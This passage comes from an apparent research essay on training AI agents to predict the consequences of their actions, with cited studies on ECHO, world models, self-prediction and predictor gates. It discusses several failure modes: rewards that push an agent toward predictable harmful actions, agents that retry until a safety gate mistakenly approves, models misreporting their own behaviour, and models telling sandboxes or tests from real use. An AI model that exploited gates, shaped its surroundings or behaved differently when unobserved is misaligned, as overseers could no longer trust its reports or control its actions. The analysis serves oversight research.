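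Running actions in a sandbox removes a bias that affects ordinary logs. Suppose an administrator approves only the deletions that she has privately checked. In the company's logs, 1% of deletions break something, but 40% would if nobody checked. Her checks aren't recorded in the agent's history, so a model trained on the logs would learn that deletions are nearly always safe. In the sandbox, the developers decide which action runs, and the label doesn't depend on anyone's reasons for choosing it.

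Developers can also run actions that the model would never propose, such as commands from past incidents or suggestions from other models. Training on these examples doesn't directly make the model more likely to issue the commands if the next-token loss covers only the recorded effects.

Branching at every step quickly multiplies the number of runs. Five candidate actions at each of four successive steps require 625 runs ($5^4$), and each run may need a simulated night. It makes more sense to branch only at decisions where a mistake would do serious harm, and to follow each branch without branching again.

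### How a reward for accuracy favours predictable actions

Suppose the developers add a prediction score, with weight $\lambda$, to the task reward, and apply the total to everything the agent wrote, including the action. Action A earns a task reward of 1.0 and a prediction score of 0.5. Action B does the job slightly less well, for 0.9, but its effects are easier to predict, so its prediction score is 0.95. The totals are

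$$R_A = 1.0 + 0.5\lambda, \qquad R_B = 0.9 + 0.95\lambda.$$

B wins when $0.45\lambda > 0.1$, or $\lambda$ is above about 0.22. Training then favours the worse action because the model can predict it better.

Even under a proper scoring rule, a model that both chooses an action and predicts its effects can improve its expected score by choosing an action whose effects are more certain. If the model predicts an effect's true probability, $p$, its expected Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$, and its choice of action determines $p$. Suppose two ways to free disk space work equally well, but one breaks another team's job 30% of the time and the other always breaks it. The expected penalties are 0.21 and 0, so the reward favours the action that is certain to do damage.

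Some preference for predictable actions might be welcome, since they are easier to supervise. But an action can be both predictable and harmful, such as wiping the entire disk. The agent could also make its surroundings more predictable, for instance by switching off the nightly jobs before it deletes the cache, so that no job can fail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for cases where making a prediction can change reality, as when customers alter their finances to get a better result from a credit-risk model. The agent's influence here is more direct, because it acts on the system whose future it predicts.

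A theorem by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, might seem to rule the problem out. They train a model to answer a question and state its confidence that the answer is right. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the confidence. One might worry that the model would learn to give answers that are sure to be wrong, with zero confidence, to avoid the penalty. But if an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model is calibrated, the expected reward is

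$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score lacks this property: a sure error earns 0, while a coin flip earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$.

The theorem works because the model predicts the same event that earns the reward. An agent doesn't meet this condition if it predicts broken jobs but its task reward depends on free disk space.

### ECHO's collapse had a different cause

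ECHO contains no reward for choosing predictable actions. To see the difference, let $\ell_\theta(a)$ be the prediction loss after action $a$. The gradient of the average loss has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \ell_\theta(a) = \underbrace{\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(a)}_{\text{predict better}} + \underbrace{\sum_a \ell_\theta(a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a)}_{\text{choose easier actions}}.$$

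ECHO's prediction loss treats the commands in the transcript as given, so it trains the model only to predict better. When a reward for accuracy also applies to the action, the model is trained to choose actions whose effects are easier to predict as well.

Even so, too much weight on prediction caused trouble. Shrivastava and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.001 to 0.2, and those from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. At 0.1, the agent's performance levelled off or got worse. At 0.2, runs could collapse into rollouts whose terminal output was easy to predict but useless for the task. (It is a coincidence that this is close to the 0.22 in the constructed case, because the two weights multiply different quantities.)

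My best guess at the mechanism would be damage through shared weights, though "guess" is the right word for it.

The same weights choose the commands and predict their output, so a strong prediction loss can make the agent choose worse commands. An agent degraded this way issues malformed or repetitive commands, whose output is easy to predict. If all its attempts then fail, GRPO has no successful attempt to reinforce and can't correct the agent's behavior.

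Other results at least confirm that training on predictions alone changes what an agent does. When Shrivastava and colleagues switched off the task reward and continued for up to 100 steps with only the prediction loss, success rose by 10.0 percentage points on a set of Python scripting tasks and fell by 3.9 on a set of broader shell tasks. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, found larger effects with a 7-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld:

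| Prediction training | Success before task training | Success after task training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 71.9% |
| Next-token loss on the next state | 2.1% | 55.2% |
| Reward for predictions close to the next state | 31.8% | 81.8% |

They also compared weight changes and found that learning to predict by reward and learning to act relied on similar input features but changed the model's internal outputs in nearly orthogonal directions. This suggests that one model can hold both skills without much interference, although the middle row shows that the training method matters a great deal.

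A collapse like ECHO's shows up as falling task success, and a lower weight prevents it. The harm from rewarding accurate predictions is harder to detect, because the reward can move the agent towards more harmful actions while task success barely changes. Developers would have to compare how often the agent picks each kind of action when trained with and without the reward.

### Remedies and their costs

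The simplest remedy is a small weight. With $\lambda = 0.05$, action B scores higher only if its task reward is within 0.0225 of A's. But a small weight also weakens the training signal for prediction, and in ECHO the prediction loss could fluctuate or rise at weights below 0.01. A small weight also doesn't help when two actions earn the same task reward, because the prediction term then decides between them at any positive weight. Such ties are likely when actions differ in their side effects, which the task reward often ignores.

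Developers can instead train the action's tokens on the task reward alone. Once the agent has committed to an action, it writes 16 predictions of its effects, and GRPO compares these predictions only with each other. All 16 are scored against the same sandbox record, so the only extra work is generating the additional text. Predicting and acting still share weights, so a collapse like ECHO's remains possible.

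Bengio and colleagues go further by proposing a separate predictor that gets no feedback from its deployed outputs. This rules out even choosing between saved versions of the predictor by their errors after deployment. Outcomes that people observe later may be used only as ordinary data in a subsequent training run. Under the sandbox proposal, one model would then propose actions and another would learn from the records. If a prediction influences its own outcome and several different predictions would each come true, the program around the predictor picks one by explicit, audited criteria.

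Using a separate model to make the predictions requires a second large model and may make them less accurate. Damani and colleagues compared a combined model, which answers questions and rates its own confidence, with a separate classifier trained to judge another model's answers. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. On unfamiliar questions, the combined model scored 0.68 and the classifier 0.58. One possible explanation they give is that a single model can use what it worked out while answering to judge its confidence. The experiment used 7-billion-parameter models and factual questions, so the gap could be larger or smaller for agents.

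The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues also covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. It excludes mistakes caused by a lack of data, which are the more likely problem in the disk-space example.

Developers can also score the model on another agent's actions, so that it can't influence how hard the predictions are. This works well for evaluation, as in ECHO's test on runs by Qwen3-32B. Training only on another agent's actions would leave gaps wherever the model tends to act differently, so it is better to include the model's own actions as well, without using the prediction reward to train how it chooses them.

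### What models know about their own behaviour

None of this tells an overseer which action the model will take. The evidence that models can answer that themselves is poor.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model had solved a programming task. The estimator could read the code and the proposed fix but could not run anything. On 100 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 22% of the time and predicted 77%, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded 35% of the time and predicted 73%, and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 27% of the time and predicted 61%. Before any work began, Gemini's average estimate was 99%.

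Telling the estimator to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes by about the same amount, and subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate could have done the same. Asking several models is not much of a safeguard either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the agent would succeed, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. These models are no longer the newest, and nobody had trained them to make such forecasts using records of their own successes and failures.

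Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on household tasks in ALFWorld. At every step, the agent estimated the probability that its attempt would eventually succeed, and a Brier reward compared this estimate with the outcome. Calibration error, the average gap between estimated probability and actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Task success stayed at about 20%, so rewarding accurate predictions did no visible harm here. The event the agent predicted, task success, was also the event it was rewarded for, as in the theorem of Damani and colleagues.

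Much of the improvement came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error, even though it couldn't tell any two attempts apart. The trained agent got better at recognizing early which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. In a second text game, TextWorld, this second ability did improve in the first few steps.

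A gate has to distinguish a good action from a bad one within the same job, and this ability barely improved. Hathidara concludes that training would need signals that contrast attempts at the same task. Running several actions from one snapshot provides such a contrast.

Predicting success is still different from predicting behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models did things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, or break a policy while using tools. They then asked the models to predict these rates and computed how well the predictions tracked the differences between situations:

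| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, with the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the same items | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking a model about itself seems to give no more information than asking it about AI agents in general. It also adds a bias, since models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. A model's statement that "I would not delete that" is therefore weak reassurance. The agent incidents of 2026 show a similar gap between what models say and what they do.

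The experiments had two limits. In tests with many steps, the models saw only the opening situation, from which anyone would find it hard to forecast a long run. The experiments also could not fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting, so the models may have feigned some of their apparent ignorance.

Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on measurements of each model's own behaviour. The models could learn to predict the behaviours they had trained on, but the skill did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. Training also changed the behaviours being predicted, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training.

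Developers with a sandbox can measure the model's behaviour instead of asking the model about it. They restore one snapshot 300 times, let the model choose freely each time, and count how often it deletes the cache. These frequencies, combined with predictions of what each action does, give the overall risk in the sum above. If the model never deletes the cache in 300 tries, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agent that faces the same choice 100 times a day would delete the cache about once a day. Developers also have to repeat the count after every update to the model.

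## Whether the skill carries over to new and real settings

Premise 4 is that the skill carries over to real settings. A model trained in the disk-space sandbox may predict the effects of deletions very well there, but less well at a company that schedules its jobs with different software and lists folder owners in a spreadsheet. This section assumes that the model isn't trying to mislead anyone, so a bad prediction is an honest mistake.

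An overseer needs an agent's predictions to stay accurate in new settings. Most studies instead measure whether training on predictions helps an agent complete more tasks there. An agent that learned in its sandbox to always ask before deleting a shared folder might do well at a new company without knowing which jobs a deletion would break. Another agent might predict exactly which jobs would break but still be bad at finding a different way to free space.

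Shrivastava and colleagues measured both task success and prediction of terminal output on tasks unlike those used in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on 71 unfamiliar terminal tasks from 12.1% to 17.9%, but barely changed how well the model predicted terminal output. With ECHO's added prediction loss, the predictions improved clearly, while the success rate ended only slightly higher, at 19.8%. GRPO alone therefore accounted for three quarters of the total gain in success rate but almost none of the gain in prediction.

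### New tasks on a familiar kind of machine

A new task in the same kind of software is the smallest change from training. Shrivastava and colleagues repeated their prediction test on Qwen3-32B's runs with two less familiar sets of tasks. One was the 71 unfamiliar tasks, which cover data processing, system operations and software development. The other was TBLite, a benchmark of 100 tasks that are easier than those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, so small models can solve some of them. The table gives the average loss per token of terminal output (lower is better).

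| Test tasks | Qwen3-8B, before and after ECHO | Qwen3-14B, before and after ECHO |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as training | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| 71 unfamiliar tasks | 0.46 → 0.32 | 0.39 → 0.31 |
| TBLite | 0.35 → 0.25 | 0.30 → 0.23 |

One way to put a number on transfer is to divide the improvement on new tasks by the improvement on familiar ones:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{L^{\text{new}}_{\text{before}} - L^{\text{new}}_{\text{after}}}{L^{\text{familiar}}_{\text{before}} - L^{\text{familiar}}_{\text{after}}}.$$

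By this measure, roughly half of the improvement carried over. For Qwen3-14B, the share was 0.47 (0.08/0.17) on the 71 tasks and 0.41 on TBLite. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.64 on the 71 tasks and 0.45 on TBLite.

This ratio is crude and could be off in either direction. Terminal output contains things that no model can predict, such as random file names. If the unfamiliar tasks produce more of them, the loss there could never have fallen to 0.07, and the ratio understates how well the skill carries over. The ratio could also overstate this, because part of the improvement probably comes from learning how the harness formats its replies, such as where it prints the exit code. That helps on all three sets as long as they share a harness, but it would be useless at a company that runs its agents in a different one.

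A model can also go on learning in the new setting. Besides the gain on Python scripting tasks and the loss on TBLite described in the previous section, practice at prediction alone raised the smaller model's success rate by 5.2 percentage points on the 71 unfamiliar tasks. These figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they look:

- They measure task success and leave open whether the predictions improved.
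- The model practised on the kind of task that the researchers then tested. Only for the Python tasks does the paper describe separate tasks for practice (828) and testing (100).
- The paper reports the best change for each set, and gives a margin of about 2.5 points for an average over 100 tasks. The gain of 5.2 and the loss of 3.9 are not far outside that margin.

The 10.0-point Python gain is large enough to take seriously. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that Python tasks helped because a failing script prints an error message that points to the mistake, while TBLite tasks depend more on files, settings and running processes that the terminal rarely displays. If they are right, learning from terminal output helps least with effects like those in the disk-space example, where the command prints nothing and damages someone else's job.

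### From terminals to search engines

*Qwen-AgentWorld* includes a more demanding test. The Qwen team used reinforcement learning to train a model with no special training in predicting environments on terminal output alone. Every ten steps, they scored its predictions in four domains, including tool calls through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to outside tools.

| Domain | Before | After 100 steps | Gain |
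|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 | +14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | +11.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | +11.8 |
| Tool calls | 53.5 | 58.5 | +5.0 |

The scores rate predictions, not completed tasks, so this is direct evidence that skill at prediction can transfer between domains. The Qwen team concludes that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond to actions, such as how errors spread and how changes build up over several turns.

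That conclusion seems too strong. The gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten steps, and a model can't learn from practice with terminals what a search engine will return for a particular query. A more modest explanation is that the model learned to give complete replies in the right format, keep them consistent with earlier turns, and leave out commentary. The score averages five qualities, and these habits would raise several of them. The Qwen team does have some evidence against a purely cosmetic explanation. When they trained the smaller of their two finished models on all seven domains, factuality improved by 11.3%, the largest relative gain of the five qualities.

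Which explanation is right matters to an overseer, because a general habit of tracking what earlier commands changed would be useful on any server, while knowledge of what one set of servers tends to contain would not help on different ones and could mislead.

Web search improved but remained the hardest domain. Its replies also depend the most on the world outside the machine. This is a bad sign for premise 4, because real settings are more like web search in this respect than like a fresh container.

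### From simulating a terminal to using one

A model that predicts well when asked to act as a terminal may not use this ability when working on its own task. The Qwen team tested this by giving the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to a model they had trained on single predictions, with no tool calls. They compared each explicit forecast of a command's output in the model's reasoning with the actual output. This comparison produced the rise from 69.9% to 78.3% mentioned in the first section.

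The ability therefore seems to carry over from simulating to acting, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The figure covers only turns on which the model made an explicit forecast. The models before and after training also issued different commands and forecast at different moments, so some of the rise could come from forecasting in easier situations. Giving both models the same histories and commands would remove this problem, as the test on Qwen3-32B's runs did for ECHO.

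The same training raised task success on benchmarks with no counterpart in the training data. On Claw-Eval, which tests everyday digital work such as scheduling and sorting email, the score rose from 53.6 to 64.9. On the current version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, it rose from 62.3 to 71.3. An agent could achieve gains this large by thinking harder about its next step, even if many of its forecasts were wrong.

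Habits can carry over along with knowledge. In another *Qwen-AgentWorld* experiment, the Qwen team trained one search agent in fictional worlds written by their model and another with a live search engine. They told the simulator to leave complete answers out of its search snippets, so the first agent had to open pages to find them. Both agents initially opened about 2.5 pages per task. After training, the agent from the fictional worlds opened 4.0, while the agent with the live search engine opened 1.5 because real snippets often contained enough information.

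The habit was useful in this case. On a benchmark of real search tasks, the agent from the fictional worlds scored 50.3% and the other agent scored 45.6%. But the first agent had learned a rule from a simulator and kept following it where it no longer held. A model that predicts consequences could carry over a harmful rule in the same way. If every cache in its sandboxes held only copies, it would learn that deleting a cache never destroys anything.

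### Predicting for an agent that behaves differently

A predictor can also meet unfamiliar actions in familiar surroundings. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, fine-tuned small models on recorded runs, mostly by GPT-4o, in text games and in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Their test of long runs works as follows:

1. An agent attempts a task inside the learned model, which invents every reply.
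2. The researchers write down the agent's actions.
3. They replay the same actions in the actual game and check whether the task succeeds.

They divide the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's success rate when it plays the actual game directly:

$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success of replayed actions}}{\text{success in the actual game}}.$$

A perfect learned model would give a ratio close to 1. The ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld across seven agents, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where search results are too varied for the model to predict accurately.

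The ratio also depended on which agent was acting. GPT-4o-mini completes 12.6% of the tasks in SciWorld, a text game about science experiments. When the learned model had trained on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o, the actions GPT-4o-mini chose inside it succeeded only 6.2% of the time on replay, a ratio of 0.49. Li and colleagues attribute this to weaker agents taking actions that don't help with the task and seldom appear in a strong agent's runs. When they trained the model on 1,000 runs from each of four agents instead, the ratio rose to 0.81. They conclude that a world model needs broad "behavioral coverage", meaning training data from agents that act in different ways.

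This would be an important lesson for oversight, because the actions that most need a good prediction are mistakes, and a competent agent's records contain few of them. But the support for it is thin. These are the ratios for the four agents that contributed no runs to the mixed training data:

| Agent | Trained on GPT-4o only | Trained on four agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.81 |
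| GPT-4-turbo | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Li and colleagues count GPT-4-turbo as an improvement, but a ratio of 1.16 is further from 1 than 1.06, so the learned model's agreement with the game may have got worse. Gemini's ratio fell, and the average success rate of the replayed actions barely changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one weak agent. The conclusion is probably still right, because a model can't easily learn the effects of actions that are missing from its data.

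### New rooms, with the answers supplied

In ALFWorld, Li and colleagues also tested the model on rooms with new layouts and on kinds of room it had never seen. Replayed actions still succeeded about as often as actions chosen in the actual game. The researchers take this as a sign that the model learned how the game works instead of memorizing rooms.

For ALFWorld and SciWorld, though, the researchers gave the model the game's own description of the starting state, which can include things the player can't see, such as what is inside a closed drawer. The model then predicted the next reply exactly 99.9% of the time in ALFWorld and 98.6% in SciWorld. Without such a description, it did so 70.6% of the time in TextWorld and 79.1% in WebShop. Part of the difference arises because TextWorld can describe one state in several ways, so a correct prediction may not match the reply word for word.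 An agent at a new company won't have a comparable description, such as a complete list of which jobs read which folders.

A single real observation can supply some of the information a learned model lacks. When Li and colleagues started WebShop runs with actual search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The learned model had evidently captured how the shop works but lacked information about its products. This suggests that an agent in an unfamiliar environment should gather information before it predicts. Before forecasting the effect of deleting the cache, for example, it could use read-only commands to list the programs that have files open there and search the job schedules for the folder's path.

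### Experiments on new problems

*MLE-World* tests prediction on new tasks in a domain where delay is a serious problem. An agent writes programs that train machine learning models for Kaggle competitions, and a small model with 4 billion parameters reads each program, the installed packages, an overview of the data and the time limit. It then predicts, in order, the type of error (if any), the terminal output, the validation score (a measure of the trained model's quality) and whether the program will write a file to submit. The researchers trained the small model on about 497,000 recorded runs, more than half of which had crashed.

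The trained model's predicted output matched the actual output 77.9% of the time on new programs for the 17 competitions in its training data, compared with 41.1% for a version of DeepSeek, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. On three competitions outside its training data, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, against 42.1% for DeepSeek, which cut its lead from 36.8 percentage points to 11.2. DeepSeek did about equally well on both sets, so most of the drop probably came from the trained model's unfamiliarity with the new competitions rather than from their difficulty.

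A baseline that uses only statistics about the competition, and ignores the program, predicts the validation score to within 5% in 55.2% of cases, compared with 78.1% for the trained model. This indicates how much familiarity with a competition helps, and no such statistics exist for a new one. The model did much more than look up old results, though. Copying the record of the most similar program in the training data gave the right output only 28.0% of the time.

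The model's errors depended more on the information in its input than on how often an outcome appeared in training. It predicted every syntax error in the test, although these made up only 8.2% of the crashes in training, because a syntax error is visible in the code. It was worst at predicting timeouts, because it has to estimate the running time from the sizes of the program's model and data. If this pattern holds for other software, an overseer should trust predictions about effects that follow from the command and the files the agent has read, and be wary of predictions that depend on how busy a server is.

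### What these studies call real

The papers often compare a learned model with "the real environment". This phrase usually refers to another sandbox or to a game.

| Study | What supplies the true outcomes | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and colleagues | Docker containers | Prediction and task success |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Mostly containers and virtual machines, plus live web search | Prediction and task success |
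| Li and colleagues | Text games, a simulated shop and a benchmark of tool calls | Exact prediction and success of replayed actions |
| *MLE-World* | Actual runs of self-contained programs | Prediction and competition results |

The difference between a sandbox and a real setting hardly matters for the programs in *MLE-World*. A program that trains a model in a container really does train it, and its score would be much the same anywhere. But because the results depend so little on the program's surroundings, the study can't show whether a model can predict damage outside the program it is reading about.

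None of these four studies tested a trained predictor on an organization's live systems. Developers could do this safely by having the model watch a company's administrators and predict the effect of each command before it runs, without taking any action itself. They could then compare the predictions with the company's monitoring data. The main drawback is that the test would take a long time, because damage is rare. If one command in 500 harms another team, the developers need about 10,000 commands to observe 20 cases. Administrators also tend to avoid commands that they expect to cause trouble, so the harm they do cause would be harm they didn't expect, which makes these cases a reasonable sample for testing a predictor that is supposed to catch surprises.

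### Correcting the model with a few real outcomes

If the skill only partly carries over to a new setting, developers can try to improve it with a small number of outcomes from that setting. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, for a problem where real outcomes are extremely expensive. They wanted to train a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. They estimated that reinforcement learning would need 25,600 proposals, and that testing each one by training a model takes about 45 GPU-hours (hours of work for one specialized processor). Testing them all would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

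So they used predictions as the reward. A second language model, whose weights never change, reads a set of records from real experiments and estimates how much a new proposal would help. The difficulty is that training then favours proposals that the predictor overrates. Let $r$ be the predicted gain and $g$ the real gain, both on the same scale. The average real gain of the proposals is

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \mathbb{E}[r] + \mathbb{E}[g - r].$$

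Training raises the first term on the right but provides no signal about the second, which becomes more negative as the proposals shift towards cases the predictor gets wrong.

Repeatedly choosing the proposal with the best predicted effects favors proposals that look good by chance, even when the predictor is right on average. Suppose eight proposals are all worthless, and the predictor's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The best-looking proposal will, on average, seem better than it is by about 1.4 times the typical error.

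Lin and colleagues correct the predictor in a loop:

1. The predictor starts with the records of 100 real experiments.
2. The proposing model trains for a while on predicted gains.
3. The researchers run some of its current proposals for real, choosing those that the predictor rates highest.
4. They add the measured gains to the predictor's records, and training resumes.

Steps 3 and 4 mostly kept the predictor's rankings from degrading; without them, it eventually ranked proposals worse than random guessing would. On training setups it had not seen, the finished model's proposals gave an average improvement of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte (a measure of how well a language model predicts text), compared with 6.5 for GPT-6-sol, a frontier model. These figures are for the more common type of language model, which writes one token after another. Even then, 39.2% of the trained model's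 proposals made performance worse. All these outcomes were measured in actual training runs.

Lin and colleagues' choice to check the outcomes of the most favourably rated actions carries over to the disk-space example. A gate lets through the actions that the model considers harmless, so the damaging errors are those where the model was confident and wrong, and these checks find them.

*MLE-World* takes the opposite approach and does real runs when the model is unsure. It measures confidence by the probability the model gives to its predicted error type, which is the first token it writes. The system runs a program if this probability falls below a threshold or if the program's predicted score is the best so far. Otherwise it relies on the prediction. This cut the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%, while the agents' competition results stayed about the same. In a separate comparison,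 it needed 19% less running time than skipping runs at random, for similar results.

This works because accuracy rose with confidence, but the researchers measured that on the competitions in the training data. A model in an unfamiliar setting can be confident because it misses what is different. The system also never runs a program that it predicts will time out, so it can't detect when that prediction is wrong. Developers would do better to check some actions that the model is unsure about, some that it is confident are safe, and a few chosen at random.

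Observing the damage from an irreversible action means causing it, but a reversible action can often provide the same information. The administrators could rename the cache folder for one night instead of deleting it. In the morning, they find that one job has failed because it could not find its files, and another has spent hours rebuilding them. They then change the name back. The test uses some computing time and delays a report, but the second team keeps its data. With a predictor like that of Lin and colleagues, the developers could add this record to the text the model reads, which could improve its next prediction about the folder without retraining.

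### Letting predictions decide which actions run

Predictions that carry over only partly can still be useful, depending on how much an agent relies on them. Li and colleagues tested this in WebShop, where a purchase ends the task and can't be undone. Before buying, the agent uses the learned model to predict whether the purchase would succeed. If the model predicts failure, the agent keeps shopping. The researchers varied how many of these checks the agent could make. An earlier version of the paper, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), also includes results for up to 50 checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed for four of the seven agents.

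| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

All seven agents did at least slightly better with checks than without. But adding more checks did not steadily improve results, and GPT-5 lost nearly all of the benefit at 50 checks. Most differences between neighbouring columns are small enough to be due to chance. The earlier version of the paper attributes the pattern to distribution shift: each check adds to the text the agent works from, which changes its behaviour and takes it further from the runs the learned model was trained on.

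Repeated attempts may be a simpler cause. An agent that tries again after every refusal is in effect searching for a mistake in the predictor. Suppose the predictor approves a bad purchase 10% of the time, and its errors are independent. An agent that proposes only bad purchases will get at least one approved within two attempts 19% of the time, and within ten attempts 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Real errors are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but an overseer should probably limit how often an agent may try again before a person reviews its proposals.

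The agent in WebShop checked for success, while the gates that Zhao and colleagues tested checked for harm. Those gates had mixed results for safety and reduced the number of tasks completed, but their predictors had not been trained on recorded outcomes. Such training should help in the sandbox, and premise 4 concerns how much of that improvement carries over to a new company.

A small calculation shows what is at stake. Let $h$ be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, $m$ the share of harmful actions that the predictor misses, and $f$ the share of harmless actions that it blocks by mistake. If the agent proposes a fresh action after each refusal, the share of harmful actions among those that run is

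$$\frac{hm}{hm + (1-h)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose 5% of proposals are harmful. These error rates are invented, but a drop of this size would not be surprising given the results above:

| | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful share of actions that run | Proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Gate in the sandbox | 20% | 5% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Same gate at a new company | 60% | 20% | 3.8% | 21% |

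The gate prevents almost four fifths of the harm in the sandbox, but about a quarter at the new company. It also blocks more than twice as many proposals there, and nine tenths of those it blocks are harmless, so people at the company would have good reason to switch it off.

This tradeoff is harder over longer horizons, which cover more kinds of damage but make the gate less reliable about each. The gate has to predict a whole night of effects to detect that a deletion will break another team's job, but several of the predictors that Zhao and colleagues tested did markedly worse beyond a single step. Developers could measure $m$ and $f$ separately for effects within a minute, an hour and a night, and let the gate block actions only on horizons where it does more good than harm. On longer horizons, it could show a person its forecast as a warning.

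At the new company, wrongly blocked actions are easier to measure than missed harms. A person who reviews blocked actions will soon notice how many were harmless, but missed harms are among the actions that ran, which nobody reviews. In the last row of the table, 790 of every 1,000 proposed actions run and 30 of those do harm, so someone who reviews a random 100 of the actions that ran should find about four harmful ones.

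## How well models can tell a sandbox from real use

Premise 5 is that the model answers the same way when it believes the effects are real. The risk to this premise depends first on whether models can tell a sandbox from real use. A model that can't distinguish the disk-space sandbox from the real server may still guess which one it is in, but it will guess the same way in both, so it can't be candid in one and evasive in the other.

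### Copies and tests

Simulation awareness is a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated, and evaluation awareness is its belief that someone is testing it. A model can have either belief without the other. Suppose a company has its agent rehearse a disk cleanup on a copy of the server and tells it so. The agent knows that the files are copies but has no reason to suspect a test. Later, on the real server, the agent finds another team's only copy of some files in a folder labelled as a cache. It suspects that somebody planted them there to test it, but still believes that the files are real.

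A model can suspect that its environment is simulated without suspecting an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave eight models simulated hacking challenges to see whether they would attack outsiders uninvolved in the exercise. Most of the models considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs whether the challenge might be an alignment test. All the models knew their hacking skill was being tested, because the instructions described a competition.

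Premise 5 is about whether the model believes the effects are real, so simulation awareness is more relevant to it than evaluation awareness. Many of the available tests measure evaluation awareness, which is at best a rough proxy for simulation awareness.

### Clues in the environment and clues in the task

Many small details can reveal that a server is a copy. The command history may be empty and the data suspiciously tidy, with every file created in the same minute. Nobody else is logged in, and every request to the internet fails.

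Another weakness of environments written by a language model is that the simulator makes mistakes that running software wouldn't. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra noticed a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, whose code made a comparison that could never be true. But the model also claimed that a file's checksum was probably fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, when it actually had 64.

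Even a user's writing style can be a clue that a model is being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) combined programming questions with paragraphs written either like an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, or like an ordinary user. Models classified the researcher-style messages as evaluations 13 to 27 percentage points more often.

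Other clues are in the task itself. If someone asks an agent to help make AI models less likely to resist replacement, the agent might suspect a test however convincing its surroundings are. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separate the two kinds of clue by putting real tasks into a simulated environment:

1. They logged ordinary sessions in which AISI staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
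2. A language model summarised each session as a task.
3. The model under study attempted these tasks in an evaluation scaffold, in which a second language model played the user and wrote the tools' replies.
4. Models then read one real session and one re-created session, in random order, and said which was more likely to come from an evaluation.

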